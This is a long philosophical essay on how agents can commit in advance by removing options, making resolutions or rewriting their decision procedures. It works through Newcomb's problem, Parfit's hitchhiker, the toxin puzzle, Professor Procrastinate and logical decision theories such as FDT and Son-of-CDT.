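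Deleting an option helped the player who lost it in some games, usually less than a third, and helped the opponent in about half. The player who lost the option gained most often when both players had many options, such as six each, and rarely when the opponent had only a few.

This difference is roughly what one would expect. The first player chooses the best available response, so losing a random option tends to lower that player's payoff unless the opponent reacts in a way that helps. The opponent loses no options, and when payoffs are random, a change in the first player's behaviour is about as likely to help the opponent as to hurt them. Even a player who deliberately removes an opponent's options can end up worse off. *When does restricting your opponent's freedom hurt you?* (Pei, 2016) gives an example in which a player who can remove only a limited number of options does better to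 remove none.

The figure of a third is weak evidence about whether Ann should throw out her wheel, because the simulation deleted an arbitrary option, while she picks the one whose loss will help her. Real conflicts also have a structure that random payoffs lack. For example, both drivers badly want to avoid a crash, and this shared fear makes Ben swerve. The simulation also counted how often a player gained but not how much, and it assumed that the opponent always sees the deletion.

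Averaging over equilibria can also show gains and losses when the outcome hasn't changed. If the three equilibria of chicken are treated as equally likely, removing the wheel raises Ann's average payoff from 2.89 to 4 and lowers Ben's from 2.89 to 2. But if everyone in town knows that Ben always swerves, Ann would have got 4 and Ben 2 even if she had kept the wheel.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

In another of Parfit's examples, a driver offers a traveller stranded in the desert a lift to town for $1,000, which the traveller can get only once they arrive. Both care only about their own interests, and the driver won't make the trip unless he expects to be paid. Once in town, the traveller is safe and would gain nothing by paying, so CDT and EDT both recommend refusing, just as they recommend taking the second box when the first is visibly full. If the driver foresees this, he leaves the traveller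 behind.

Suppose dying in the desert is as bad for the traveller as losing $1,000,000, and the driver is right 99% of the time about whether someone will pay. A traveller who would refuse to pay gets a free ride one time in a hundred and otherwise dies, for an expected loss of $990,000. If the traveller can sign the money over before getting into the car, and the driver can confirm this, the traveller loses only $1,000. Signing is worth $989,000, the same as dropping the second box in front of a predictor that is certain to notice.

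Signing removes the traveller's option of refusing to pay in town, because the money is no longer theirs to withhold. A written promise to pay would be weaker, because the traveller could still refuse, though the driver might then sue. Schelling observes that companies count the ability to be sued as one of their legal privileges, since nobody would lend to a borrower they couldn't sue. But a lawsuit doesn't threaten someone with no assets, and a traveller who plans to leave town that evening may not fear one either.

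If the traveller signs the money over and the driver receives it at once, the driver has no reason to make the trip. Schelling notes that an agreement needs a promise from each person whose final action is beyond the other's control. The traveller can solve this problem by irrevocably instructing a bank to pay the driver only when they reach town, so that the driver has to make the trip to get the money.

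Signing the money over doesn't help if the driver can only read the traveller's character. Suppose he can't check a transfer, but can tell from someone's face, with 99% accuracy, whether they would pay if they were free not to. A traveller who signed the money over because they would otherwise keep it still looks like someone who wouldn't pay, so the driver leaves, even though he would have got his $1,000.

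| Traveller | Driver who checks only the transfer | Driver who reads only character |
|---|---|---|
| Would refuse in town, signs nothing | Drives off | Almost certainly drives off |
| Would refuse in town, signs the money over | Gives the lift | Almost certainly drives off |
| Would pay in town, signs nothing | Drives off | Almost certainly gives the lift |

With the second driver, the traveller needs to be trustworthy, and no document can substitute for that. A driver who is good at detecting lies is easier to deal with, because the traveller can truthfully tell him that the money is already signed over, and he will believe it even if he can't check.

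People can't always give up the ability to break a promise. Schelling imagines a kidnapper who wants to let his prisoner go but fears that the prisoner will inform on him. The prisoner would gladly give up the ability to talk to the police, but can't. Schelling suggests that the prisoner confess to a shameful act, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, who could then use it for blackmail. The prisoner could still go to the police, but would have a strong reason not to.

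## When a choice is no longer available

Schelling's prisoner can still go to the police after giving his kidnapper a secret to use against him, while a person who burns a bridge can no longer cross it. Many cases lie between these two, and an earlier self needs to know how firmly it has closed off a choice before relying on that restriction. As Verbeek reports in *Rational Self-Commitment* (2007), Jon Elster holds that an agent commits itself when an earlier act leaves the later self with only some of the alternatives it would otherwise have had, and when this act is easier and less burdensome than doing the right thing unaided. This definition doesn't settle which alternatives count as available in either case.

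### The second box in five states

Suppose it is noon, the predictor has already acted, and an agent is about to leave with only the first box. The $1,000 could be in any of these states:

| Where the $1,000 is | Can the agent take it? | What could change the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| In ashes | No | Nothing |
| In a safe, and a friend has the key | Only with the friend's help | The friend's mind |
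| On the table, with a $2,000 fine for taking it | Yes | A weaker fine, or an urgent need for cash |
| On the table, but taking it is unthinkable to the agent | Disputed | A change in what the agent cares about |
| On the table, and the agent is certain to leave it | Yes | The agent's choice |

A predictor that considers only which boxes the agent will carry away has the same reason to fill the first box in all five cases. The differences matter for judging the agent's choice. If the money has been burned, the agent has only one option, and taking it isn't a mistake according to CDT. If the money is on the table with no fine attached, CDT recommends taking it, even if everyone is certain the agent won't.

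An agent that faces a fine for two-boxing can still two-box. If the fine is due in a year and the agent needs $1,000 for surgery today, it will take the second box and pay the fine later. The agent may be glad to have this option, which burning the $1,000 would have removed. But if the predictor knows about the surgery, it will leave the first box empty.

### Divers, friends and substitutes

An agent can believe that it has removed an option when it has only made the option more expensive. Suppose it throws the second box into a lake at eight, and a diver on the shore will fetch anything for $300. At noon, a CDT agent hires the diver because it still gains $700. A good predictor will have foreseen this, so throwing the box into the lake works no better than a $300 fine for taking it. Any removal that the later self can reverse for less than $1,000 fails in the same way.

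The removal doesn't have to be permanent. If the diver needs until evening to recover the box and the agent must choose by noon, dropping it in the lake is enough. Similarly, Ulysses's ropes only had to hold until the ship was out of earshot of the Sirens.

Giving the key to a friend leaves the later choice to the friend. By noon, the argument for taking both boxes is as strong for her as for the agent. If she wishes the agent well and follows CDT, she will open the safe without a bribe. If she cares only about money, the agent can offer her up to $1,000 for the key, so she will refuse only if giving it up would cost her more than that. A convinced one-boxer would be a safer choice, as would someone the agent can't reach before noon. Ulysses's sailors were good guards partly because the wax in their ears kept them from hearing the Sirens and wanting what he wanted.

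Before the prediction, even an unreliable friend's help is valuable. Let *y* be the probability that she gives in, and suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time about whether the agent will end up with the second box. Ignoring any bribe, locking up the box raises the agent's expected payoff by (1 − *y*) × $979,000. If she gives in half the time, the gain is $489,500, and each percentage point added to *y* reduces it by $9,790.

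Finally, the later self may find a substitute. Suppose the agent burns the $1,000, but the organisers will pay $1,000 in compensation to anyone who asks about a missing box. If the predictor considers only whether people take the second box, the agent can collect the compensation and the removal still works. But if the predictor leaves the first box empty for anyone it expects to end up with an extra $1,000, the compensation makes the removal useless. Substitutes are a more common problem with cravings. Pettigrew's app may end his session on the phone, but he can continue on his laptop, and a diner in a vegetarian restaurant can cross the road for a burger.

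### Decisions as options

So far, an option has been something the agent can do. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), distinguish evaluating options from selecting the right set to evaluate. CDT and EDT disagree about how to evaluate options. In *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, Hedden (2012) addresses the selection, and argues that the agent's ability to do something is the wrong test of whether it is an option.

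Hedden's main example is Jane, a hiker who comes to a raging creek. She is able to ford it, and doing so would be best, but she seriously doubts that she can. Hedden thinks it would be bizarre to call her irrational for looking for another crossing. The usual calculation of expected utility can't take her doubts into account if fording is one of her options. It averages over what might happen given that she fords the creek, so it gives no weight to the chance that she will try to cross and be swept away.

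A twin with exactly Jane's beliefs and desires might face a creek that she can't ford. If options depended on ability, Jane ought to ford her creek and her twin ought to go home, although neither could tell which applied to her. Hedden concludes that an agent must be able to take an option, must believe that she can, and must share it with anyone who has the same beliefs and desires. He argues that only decisions meet all three conditions. On this view, Jane's options are to decide to ford the creek, to decide to turn back, and so on, and judgments of rationality apply to these decisions and not to her outward acts.

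On this view, burning the $1,000 doesn't by itself remove an option. If a thief burns it and leaves convincing fake notes in its place, the agent can no longer get the money but can still decide to take both boxes. Now suppose the money is safe but the agent believes it has burnt. On Michael Bratman's account, which Hedden uses as an illustration, people can't decide to do something if they believe the decision would fail, so this agent can't decide to take the $1,000 even though it is within reach. A convincing lie would therefore remove the later self's option as effectively as a fire it knew about, though the fire is safer because the later self might see through the lie.

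Hedden also denies that a sequence of acts is an option. At eight, an agent can't choose "keep the second box, then leave it" as a single act. It can at most decide on that plan. On Bratman's account, a sophisticated two-boxer can't even decide on it, because it expects to take both boxes whatever it decides now. Elizabeth Anscombe, by contrast, thought a prisoner on the way to interrogation could decide not to give up his comrades while knowing that he would crack under torture. If she was right, the two-boxer can decide at eight to leave the $1,000, but the decision does little good because it won't last. On either account, deciding to throw the box into the lake is better.

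Hedden's view has more trouble with outside interference. If a demon watches the agent's brain and will strike the agent down when it is about to decide to take the second box, then whether the agent can make this decision depends on something besides its beliefs and desires, contrary to the third condition. Hedden replies that the demands of rationality don't apply to someone whose ability to decide is threatened in this way. That protects his theory, but a device that blocks a decision seems to remove an option as surely as a lake does.

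### Unthinkable acts

Some people would leave the $1,000 behind because they couldn't bring themselves to touch it. Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, calls such a limit a volitional necessity. He starts with David Hume's remark that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. Frankfurt replies that a rational person who could destroy the world couldn't bring himself to do so for that reason, and that having to think it over would show that something was wrong with him. A person may even judge an act right and then find he can't go through with it. Frankfurt says such a choice is "not among his genuine options".

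These limits on choice come from what people can't help caring about, such as their children. Nobody can start or stop loving something at will, so an agent can't make taking the $1,000 unthinkable by noon just by deciding to at eight.

Frankfurt's best-known case is Martin Luther, who declared that he could do no other. In an earlier essay discussed in *Volitional Necessity and Volitional Shift*, Frankfurt wrote that this impossibility was neither logical nor causal, and that Luther knew he was in one sense able to do what he said he couldn't.

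Zimmerman (1995), in *Responsibility Regarding the Unthinkable*, doubts that Luther faced an impossibility. He describes Connie, a compassionate woman who runs to help a bleeding child while other people walk past. She can't treat ignoring the child as a serious option, but this doesn't show that it isn't an option. He compares Luther's words to those of a loan officer who says he can't approve a loan. The officer means he can't approve it without breaking the bank's rules, which he is unwilling to do.

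Zimmerman considers the suggestion that no one could decide on an unthinkable act because it never comes up for deliberation. But in Eleonore Stump's retelling of the Bible story, Ruth says both that she couldn't abandon her mother-in-law and that she has repeatedly thought over the arguments for leaving. Augustine stole pears although he found the theft wholly indefensible, but a defender of Frankfurt can answer that he didn't find it unthinkable.

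Zimmerman accepts one point in Frankfurt's favor, that people can't intentionally do what they believe they can't do. If Luther literally believed that he couldn't recant, he couldn't. Zimmerman suspects that Luther only meant he was quite unwilling, but admits that he can't prove this and leaves the question open.

A variant of the $1,000 case helps separate these possibilities. Suppose the notes come from a collection for a sick child, and the agent can't bring itself to take them. If it would take them for $50,000, its reluctance works like a large fine. If it wouldn't take them for any sum, changing the payoffs has no effect, just as it would have none if the notes had been burnt. But the agent could take the notes if it stopped caring about the child, whereas it could never take burnt ones. A volitional necessity therefore gives a predictor excellent grounds for expecting one-boxing,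 but only while the agent's concerns stay the same.

An aversion to taking the money removes the option of two-boxing only if it leaves the agent unable to decide to take the money. Hedden allows that a deep aversion might leave someone unable to decide on a murder, even if they believed they would carry it out. If the agent's aversion is like this, then on his view two-boxing isn't an option, and the agent does nothing wrong by CDT when it leaves with one box. If the agent is merely unwilling, two-boxing is still an option, and by CDT the agent is wrong to leave the $1,000 behind.

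On Scott Shapiro's view, as Verbeek describes it, an ordinary decision also removes options, because a person who has genuinely decided a question no longer has a choice about it. Verbeek imagines a modern Ulysses who decides to go home to dinner and then passes a bar called the Sirens, where his friends call out to him. If Shapiro is right, Ulysses can no longer go in. Verbeek objects that deciding would then be a perfect cure for weakness of will. If Ulysses did spend the night drinking, Shapiro would have to say that he had never really decided to go home, so no one could ever be at fault for abandoning a genuine decision. But people do abandon their decisions, and an agent that decides at eight to leave the $1,000 can still take it at noon.

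### Professor Procrastinate

An agent may also be able to leave the $1,000 but certain not to. Actualists and possibilists disagree about whether such an agent should plan around its expected failure. The standard example is Professor Procrastinate, which Holly Smith introduced in 1978 and Jackson and Pargetter took up in *Oughts, options, and actualism* (1986). In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), the professor must say whether she will review a student's paper before a job talk. She is able to review it, but if she agreed to, she would freely put it off and never do it.

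An agent with the second box can be in the same position. Suppose it follows EDT and thinks throughout that it should take only the first box, but tends to grab any money it can see. The predictor is right 99% of the time, and a trip to the lake costs $50.

| | Professor Procrastinate | One-boxer with a weakness for cash |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Agree and write the review: first-rate job for the student | Keep the second box and leave it: $990,000 |
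| Second best | Decline: second-rate job | Pay $50 to drop it: $989,950 |
| Worst | Agree and write nothing: no job | Keep it and take it: $11,000 |

Actualists hold that what people ought to do now depends on what they would do later, so the professor ought to decline and the one-boxer ought to pay the $50. Possibilists hold that it depends on what people could do later, so the professor ought to agree and write the review, and the one-boxer ought to keep its $50 and leave the second box alone.

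Both sides can accept that Professor Procrastinate is able to write the review, but they disagree about which of the things she can do are relevant options. In one sense, she can agree to the review and write it, because she can agree now and would then be able to write it. In a stricter sense, which Smith later adopted, people can do something later only if they would do it, given that they wanted to now. In this sense, Procrastinate can't write the review if she would put it off whatever she wanted today. The one-boxer also can't leave the $1,000 at noon if its present wish to leave it will have no effect then.

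Possibilism has the awkward result that someone who starts to follow its advice may bring about the worst outcome. The professor agrees to write the review, as possibilism requires, but never writes it, and the student gets no job. Possibilists reply that she also has a conditional obligation to decline, given that she won't write the review. They can also say that the one-boxer ought to drop the box, given that it would otherwise take it. The two sides then give similar practical advice, but possibilists still regard the $50 as a loss caused by a failure that the agent could and should have avoided.

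Actualism seems too lenient, since a professor could escape a duty by being the sort of person who wouldn't carry it out. It also seems to imply conflicting obligations, because the professor ought to decline but also ought to agree and write the review, which is better still. In a passage that *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes, Jackson and Pargetter reply that she can still do everything she ought to do. If she agreed and wrote the review, it would no longer be true that she would fail to write it, so she would have had no obligation to decline.

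Hedden points out that this reply doesn't work if what she ought to do depends on her beliefs, because writing the review later can't change what she believes now. He avoids the conflict by treating only the decisions she can make now as her options, and the best of these is deciding to decline. She may still deserve criticism for being weak-willed, or for believing without good evidence that she is, but not for making the wrong decision.

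Actualism is easier to accept when only the agent's own money is at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Christopher Woodard's example of Smith, who is afraid of flying and would not board the plane if she bought a ticket. It is hard to believe she should buy one anyway. The objection that actualism lets people escape their duties is weak here, because nobody else loses anything if she stays at home.

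The agent doesn't have to be certain that it will fail, either. *Probabilism* proposes a solution to the dispute that leaves open what people will freely do. In the one-boxer's case, a slight doubt is enough under ordinary expected value. Keeping the box has an expected cost of $979,000 times the chance of grabbing the cash, so the trip to the lake is worth $50 if that chance is above about one in 20,000.

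An actualist therefore has a reason to pay to remove an option that, according to a possibilist, the agent should simply decline. The contrast is clearest when the agent would fail by its own standards if it took the money. A two-boxer who follows CDT isn't weak-willed and would have to stop choosing by CDT to leave the $1,000 behind at noon, so even a possibilist who accepts CDT can't tell it to do that.

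## Removing the option or changing the chooser

An agent that will face both boxes at noon can prepare by getting rid of the $1,000 or by becoming an agent that won't take it. The second option looks easier, since the agent doesn't need a way to dispose of the money, and it might also help in games the agent doesn't know about. But a resolution made at eight has to last until noon, when a CDT agent would gain $1,000 by breaking it.

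### Extra acts or extra willpower

An agent that can bind itself may have extra acts available. Meacham defines these using complete strategies, which are rules that assign an act to every decision the agent might face. For each strategy, the agent has an act that leads directly to the outcome the strategy would have produced. At eight o'clock, one such act would lead directly to the outcome of one-boxing at noon. Dropping the second box, which prunes the decision tree, has nearly the same effect. Alternatively, the agent may have only the usual acts but enough willpower to always do what it planned.

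Meacham argues that willpower makes no difference to an agent that follows the same decision theory throughout. If its plan agrees with the theory at every step, it would have done the same things anyway. If the plan conflicts with the theory at some step, the agent won't carry it out, because doing so would mean abandoning the theory. For example, an agent that still chooses by CDT at noon will take both boxes, however firmly it resolved to take only one.

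This is close to being true by definition, so it shows only that resolve must work by getting the agent to depart from its theory, at least for a moment, not that resolve is useless. Meacham allows that one might instead treat an iron will as a kind of extra act, so that deciding at eight settles what happens at noon. Schwarz pictures binding this way, with the later self becoming an automaton that carries out the plan without deciding anything. A rational agent might then one-box even though, in his view, it could never rationally decide to. CDT evaluates choices, so it doesn't count the automaton as irrational, but an agent that spends the morning thinking the question over isn't an automaton.

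### Whether a decision can commit anyone

Jon Elster thinks that people in this position can commit themselves only by causal means, such as ropes. Verbeek explains that this follows from Elster's definition of preference. A person prefers one thing to another if and only if she chooses it when offered both, so nobody can act against a preference. Verbeek's modern Ulysses, who foresees that he will want to join his friends at the bar, therefore has to take another street. In *Team Reasoning, Framing, and Self-Control*, Gold (2013) finds the same restriction in standard decision theory, where the present self can limit later choices or change the incentives, but relying on a bare resolution is considered naive.

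Verbeek rejects Elster's definition. If a preference is a judgment that one thing is better than another, Ulysses can stand outside the bar, think that going in would be better, and still walk home. Verbeek finds a reason for him to do this in the circumstances of the later judgment. Ulysses will have to answer his friends with little time to think and a fair chance of making a mistake, so he does better to decide beforehand and treat the matter as closed. When his friends call out, he learns nothing he didn't expect, so he has no grounds for reopening it.

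Some foreseen changes of mind don't call for this. Verbeek also describes Mark, an eleven-year-old who finds girls yucky but has noticed that older boys don't. Mark has no reason to think his judgment will be worse at sixteen, so he shouldn't resolve to avoid girls for life. Verbeek agrees with Elster that Ulysses should take the other street if he doubts he could act on his decision at all.

Critics call Verbeek's kind of commitment "bootstrapping" because it seems too easy to create a reason just by deciding. Buying a non-refundable conference ticket arguably gives someone a new reason to go because it changes the world, but Ulysses has only made a decision. John Broome suggests that a decision creates no reason, only a requirement to carry it out or reconsider it. Verbeek answers with the example of a mother who has one treat for two children and decides to toss a coin, with heads for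 Peter and tails for Jane. Once it lands tails, fairness gives her a strong reason to choose Jane, and she has this reason because of how she assigned the sides. So some decisions do create reasons, but hers does so because both children have a claim to fair treatment, whereas nobody has a claim on the two-boxer to leave the $1,000 on the table.

Govert den Hartogh's account seems closer to the case of the bar. He compares a past decision to a doctor's advice, which one should follow if the doctor was better placed to judge. Verbeek tends to agree about Ulysses, but the comparison doesn't help the two-boxer much. By noon, the agent knows everything it knew at eight and has had four more hours to think. It understands that its earlier self favoured one-boxing because a commitment could still influence the predictor, and that this reason no longer applies.

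The buyer who pays $0.20 on Monday to avoid Tuesday's offer has more reason to defer to its earlier judgment, because only its Monday judgment takes the seller's accuracy into account. If it could trust itself to follow that judgment on Tuesday, it could keep the $0.20.

### Sticking to a plan

Verbeek relies on Michael Bratman's theory of plans. People have too little time and reasoning power to rethink everything, so they make partial plans and don't reconsider them unless something new turns up. That justifies the habit for people, but only weakly for an agent with nothing else to do. Such an agent loses nothing by reconsidering, and when it does, it finds that it could gain $1,000. If it leaves the plan alone anyway, it is acting out of habit in a case where the reasons for the habit don't apply.

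Other arguments for resoluteness don't depend on the question staying closed. In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, Andreou examines some arguments that if a way of deliberating is beneficial, it is rational to act as it directs, even against one's preferences at the time.

Edward McClennen's "resolute choice" is meant to avoid the losses that come with precommitment. A resolute agent picks the plan that looks best at the outset and carries it out, even where it would choose differently if starting afresh. In an example from *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017), someone wants to watch one episode of a television series during a coffee break. Watching none would be boring, and watching two would leave work unfinished, but after the first episode the viewer will want a second. A sophisticated viewer foresees this and watches nothing, despite preferring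 one episode to none at every moment, whereas a resolute viewer watches one and goes back to work.

But after the first episode, the viewer prefers to watch another. If being rational means doing well by one's current preferences, then stopping is irrational, even if the viewer would have preferred it half an hour earlier. The 2017 paper argues that, on this conception of rationality, there is no plausible account of how the earlier and later selves would both benefit from cooperating.

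Gold is more hopeful about cooperation. She suggests that a person can reason as a team of selves, asking what the whole person should do over time and then doing the present self's part. A smoker who thinks this way gives up today's cigarette for the sake of later selves, who get most of the benefit. The idea is less useful to a two-boxer, because once the predictor has filled the box or left it empty, none of the agent's selves gains if the noon self leaves the $1,000 behind.

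David Gauthier's approach fits Newcomb's problem better. He starts from David Hume's story of two farmers, one whose corn is ripe today and one whose corn will be ripe tomorrow. Both would be better off if they helped each other, but the farmer who gets help first has no reason to return it, so neither helps. Gauthier proposes that people who have given an assurance should keep it unless doing so would leave them worse off than if they had never given it. A farmer who follows this rule can sincerely promise to return the help, so both fields get harvested.

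Critics object that this lets people be ruled by the "dead hand of the past". *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* adds that the procedure can't be extended to temptation, because the viewer's preferences change. Before the break, the best way of deliberating leads the viewer to stop after one episode, but after that episode, the best way leads to watching a second. A two-boxer's preferences are as constant as the farmers', so the second objection doesn't apply in that case.

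Suppose an agent that follows Gauthier's procedure resolves at eight to take only the first box, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. The agent expects $990,000 if it keeps the resolution and would have expected $11,000 if it had never made one, so it leaves the second box alone. If the boxes are transparent and the first turns out to be empty, keeping the resolution would leave the agent with nothing, so the procedure allows it to abandon the resolution and take the $1,000. This happens one time in a hundred, which makes the procedure worth $10 more on average than dropping the second box. But a CDT agent won't follow the procedure at noon, because it doesn't care how it would have fared without the resolution, which nothing it does then can affect.

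### Paying someone to intend

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor that watches the boxes may ignore the agent's intentions. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a prize that depends entirely on what the contestant intends. A billionaire offers her $1,000,000 if, at midnight, she intends to drink a vial of toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If a brain scanner detects the intention, the money will be in her account by ten in the morning, and she doesn't have to drink the toxin to keep it.

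She would happily be ill for a day to become a millionaire. But she knows she will have no reason to drink by tomorrow afternoon, and if she plans to change her mind after midnight, she doesn't intend to drink now. Her son suggests hiring a hitman to kill her if she doesn't drink, or signing an agreement to give all her money to the political party she likes least. Her daughter, a lawyer, finds that the contract forbids outside incentives, hypnosis and forgetting. A promise to herself would help only if she were one of the unusual people who never release themselves from such promises.

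Kavka concludes that people can't intend whatever they want to, because their reasons for acting limit what they can intend, just as evidence limits what they can believe. According to *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, most philosophers who discuss the case agree that ordinary rational agents couldn't form the intention. Gauthier's procedure suggests an exception. Someone who was sure to follow it would expect to drink, because a million dollars and a day's illness is better than never having formed the intention, and this expectation would let them form it.

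Removing the option not to drink can also make it possible to intend to drink. Mele (1992), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, imagines Ted, whose enemy is an evil genius. If Ted isn't going to drink a nearby toxin on purpose, the genius gets him to drink it unknowingly, for example by making him sleepwalk. When the billionaire offers him a million dollars for intending to drink the toxin, Ted reasons that he will be ill tomorrow whatever he does, so he might as well form the intention and collect the million dollars.

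Mele attributes the difference to what Ted believes. On one common view, people can't intend to do something if they think they probably won't do it. Kavka's contestant is sure that she won't drink, since she will have no reason to. Ted has no reason to drink either, but he is sure that he will.

Ted may then have nothing to intend, since some philosophers hold that a person who intends to act must think that more than one course is open. Mele replies that Ted can still choose between drinking intentionally and drinking unintentionally. Both will make him equally ill, so he can pick either, as people do between equally good options. The prize gives him a reason to form the intention. Ted also never loses an intention unless he deliberately abandons it, and he will have no reason to abandon this one. Mele therefore thinks that Ted can win the prize.

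But losing the option doesn't guarantee that Ted forms the intention. If he merely resigned himself to swallowing the toxin, the scanner would detect no intention and he would get nothing. If the genius planned to knock him out and use a tube, Ted would have no chance to drink it intentionally. Taking away the alternative removes an obstacle to the intention, but the agent still has to form it. The scanner is like the driver who reads only a traveller's character. An ordinary contestant who arranged to lose the option would also have to spend the day ill, and Kavka's contract would probably forbid the arrangement.

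### Rewriting the decision procedure

A software agent might edit the program that makes its choices instead of making a resolution. CDT evaluates this edit by its effects, like any other act, regardless of whether the act takes place inside or outside the agent's head. At eight, throwing a box into a lake or installing a rule to take one box would affect what happens at noon, and either could influence a predictor that hasn't yet examined the agent. Meacham's argument about willpower doesn't apply, because the agent that arrives at noon no longer follows CDT.

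Rewriting the agent's decision procedure has a clear advantage over outside measures, because the agent won't want to undo the change. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* describes a CDT agent that hires an assistant, for $100 or even $100,000, to threaten to shoot it if it doesn't leave the second box behind. If the agent later gets a chance to send the assistant away for $100, it pays, because it can then take the $1,000 and come out $900 ahead. But the rewrite has to replace enough of the old procedure. If CDT still decides which rules to keep, the agent will later delete the one-boxing rule.

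Under logical decision theories, such as FDT, an agent should choose as if it controlled the output of its decision procedure. Proponents of these theories call the program that a CDT agent would write for itself "Son-of-CDT". Suppose the agent gains the power to rewrite itself at seven in the morning, and a predictor makes its forecast at nine. If the predictor will scan the agent at eight, the new program can affect the forecast, so the agent writes it to one-box. If the predictor scanned the agent at six, the agent thinks it is too late to influence the forecast and writes the program to two-box. According to Arbital, Son-of-CDT would therefore act like a logical decision theorist about correlations that arise after seven and like a causal decision theorist about older ones.

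The results can look arbitrary. In a prisoners' dilemma against its own copy, the program cooperates if the copy was made after seven and informs on it if the copy was made before, even though in both cases the copy has rewritten itself in the same way and will make the same choice as the program.

A CDT agent that rewrites itself at seven would not adopt FDT without a cut-off. Some people argue that it would if it simply wanted as much money as possible, since an FDT agent would also do well when the scan took place at six. But the agent chooses its successor by CDT. Rewriting itself can't alter a scan from six o'clock, so by the dominance argument it expects a two-boxing successor to get $1,000 more. A CDT agent does badly in Retro Blackmail for the same reason.

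Full FDT would be a good choice if the predictor examined the agent again after the rewrite. Part of the disagreement is about whether the predictor would do so, which depends on the game and not on CDT.

Son-of-CDT needn't resemble any familiar theory, either. If a CDT agent expected to meet someone who paid millions to programs that chose the first option in alphabetical order, it would rewrite itself to choose that way. The agent rewrites itself to suit those it expects to meet, so it may be badly prepared for anyone else.

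### Committing to everything at once

Dropping a box solves one problem, and only if the agent knows about that problem in time. In the essay *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Elias Schmied proposes a single "great commitment" that would also cover problems nobody has foreseen. The agent commits to doing, in every situation, whatever it would have been good to have committed to beforehand. Many supporters of FDT and related theories use LessWrong, an online forum.

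In one of Schmied's examples, a near-perfect predictor threatens to publish an embarrassing secret unless the victim pays $100. Making the threat costs a little, so the predictor makes it only if it expects the victim to pay. Someone who has made the great commitment won't pay, so they are unlikely to be threatened. They could get the same protection by removing options, either by publishing the secret themselves or by giving away their money. But they would have to do this before the predictor decided, and either measure would be worse than losing $100. In Parfit's hitchhiker, the same commitment makes the traveller pay on reaching town, so a driver who can read character gives them the lift.

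Schmied thinks it must be good to do what it would have been good to commit to, and that people can get themselves to do this much as they decide at night to get up early. In practice, the commitment amounts to following FDT's advice, but nobody has to accept that the advice is rational when the time comes. Schmied also thinks people don't need to worry about the cut-off in Son-of-CDT, because nobody has been predicting them closely enough for it to matter.

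Keeping the commitment can be very harmful, as Schmied shows with a case adapted from the philosopher William MacAskill. The last person in the universe must take one of two transparent boxes. The right box holds a glitter bomb that will take hours to clean up. The left box holds a real bomb, which a long-dead predictor put there because it expected the person to take the right box on seeing it. If it had expected them to take the left box, it would have left that box empty. The predictor is wrong once in a trillion trillion times. Judged in advance, committing to the left box avoids the cleaning at a tiny risk of burning to death, which is worthwhile unless burning is more than about a trillion trillion times as bad as cleaning. Someone who has made the commitment and still sees a bomb in the left box has been extraordinarily unlucky, and will burn to death if they keep it.

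Removing the right box in advance would have had the same result. But someone who removed it would have considered this gamble first, whereas someone who makes the great commitment accepts gambles of this kind before anyone has described them. One reader of Schmied's essay reported that part of their mind had screamed that committing without thinking it through would be extremely stupid.

Another reader asked whether they had just committed themselves to demanding $9 whenever someone offered to split $10. Arbital discusses the difficulty behind this joke, which is that if one player has committed to rejecting anything under $9 and the other to offering only $1, neither gets anything. They are much like two drivers in a game of chicken who both throw out their steering wheels. The great commitment leaves open which demands it covers. Schmied regards working this out as a research programme,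 so someone who makes the commitment now doesn't know what they have agreed to.

### Predictors that reward two-boxers

Schwarz's game Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon rewards a disposition to two-box, challenges the claim that a policy of one-boxing does better overall. Followers of FDT one-box in Newcomb's problem, so they would find the demon's opaque box empty.

Suppose the demon is also right 99% of the time. A one-boxing disposition is then worth $979,000 more than a two-boxing disposition in Newcomb's problem and $980,000 less in Newcomb's Revenge. Someone who will play exactly one of these games should therefore prefer to be a one-boxer only if the chance of playing Newcomb's problem is above about 50.03%. If they have no evidence about which game they will play, they have no reason to favour either disposition.

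The demon's game is fair by Arbital's standard for FDT, which makes it difficult for FDT's defenders to call the demon unfair. By that standard, a problem is fair if its outcome depends only on how the agent is disposed to behave, whether in that problem or any other. The demon's game qualifies because the demon cares only about what people would do in Newcomb's problem.

Experience is a better basis for choosing between the dispositions. A reader of Schwarz's post argued that people often reward those they judge trustworthy, while vengeful demons are rare. Schwarz replied that real people care about integrity, reputation and one another as well as money, so everyday cases may not be Newcomb problems. The reader is probably right about the frequencies. Lenders and employers have reasons to look for people who will keep their word. A criminal gang might prefer a recruit who wouldn't, but most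 people deal with lenders more often than with gangs. This supports becoming trustworthy, but not the much broader commitment to one-box against every predictor.

The great commitment can accommodate Schwarz's objection, but only by becoming less definite. If revenge demons were common, committing to two-boxing in Newcomb's problem would have been good, so the great commitment would require two-boxing instead of one-boxing. It remains good by definition, but agents have to guess which predictors they will meet to work out what it requires.

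### Choosing between the routes

The routes also differ in what happens when the agent learns something new. Suppose it hears at eleven that the predictor broke down and a coin toss decided whether the first box was filled. An agent that had only made a plan now has a good reason to change it, and it takes the $1,000. An agent that threw the money in the lake no longer has that option, and one that rewrote itself to take one box whatever happens will still leave the $1,000 behind. The loss from the lake is limited to $1,000, whereas a badly written decision procedure could cause losses in every later game.

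It also matters who can see the change. In a game of chicken, a rival can see a driver throw the steering wheel out of the window but can't see a resolution not to swerve, and would have to read the driver's mind or source code to detect a new decision procedure. A predictor that relies on library loans will detect none of these changes.

| | Dropping the second box | Resolving to leave it | Rewriting the decision procedure |
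|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | One game | Whatever the resolution covers | Potentially every later choice |
| Cost | $1,000 and the trip to the lake | Little, if the agent can keep it | The rewrite, and possible losses in other games |
| Reversibility | Depends on the lake and the divers | Easy to abandon | The new agent may not want to reverse it |
| Who can detect it | Anyone watching the box | Someone who can read character | Someone who can read the mind or code |
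| Foresight needed | This game, before the last evidence | The kind of game | Which predictors are likely |
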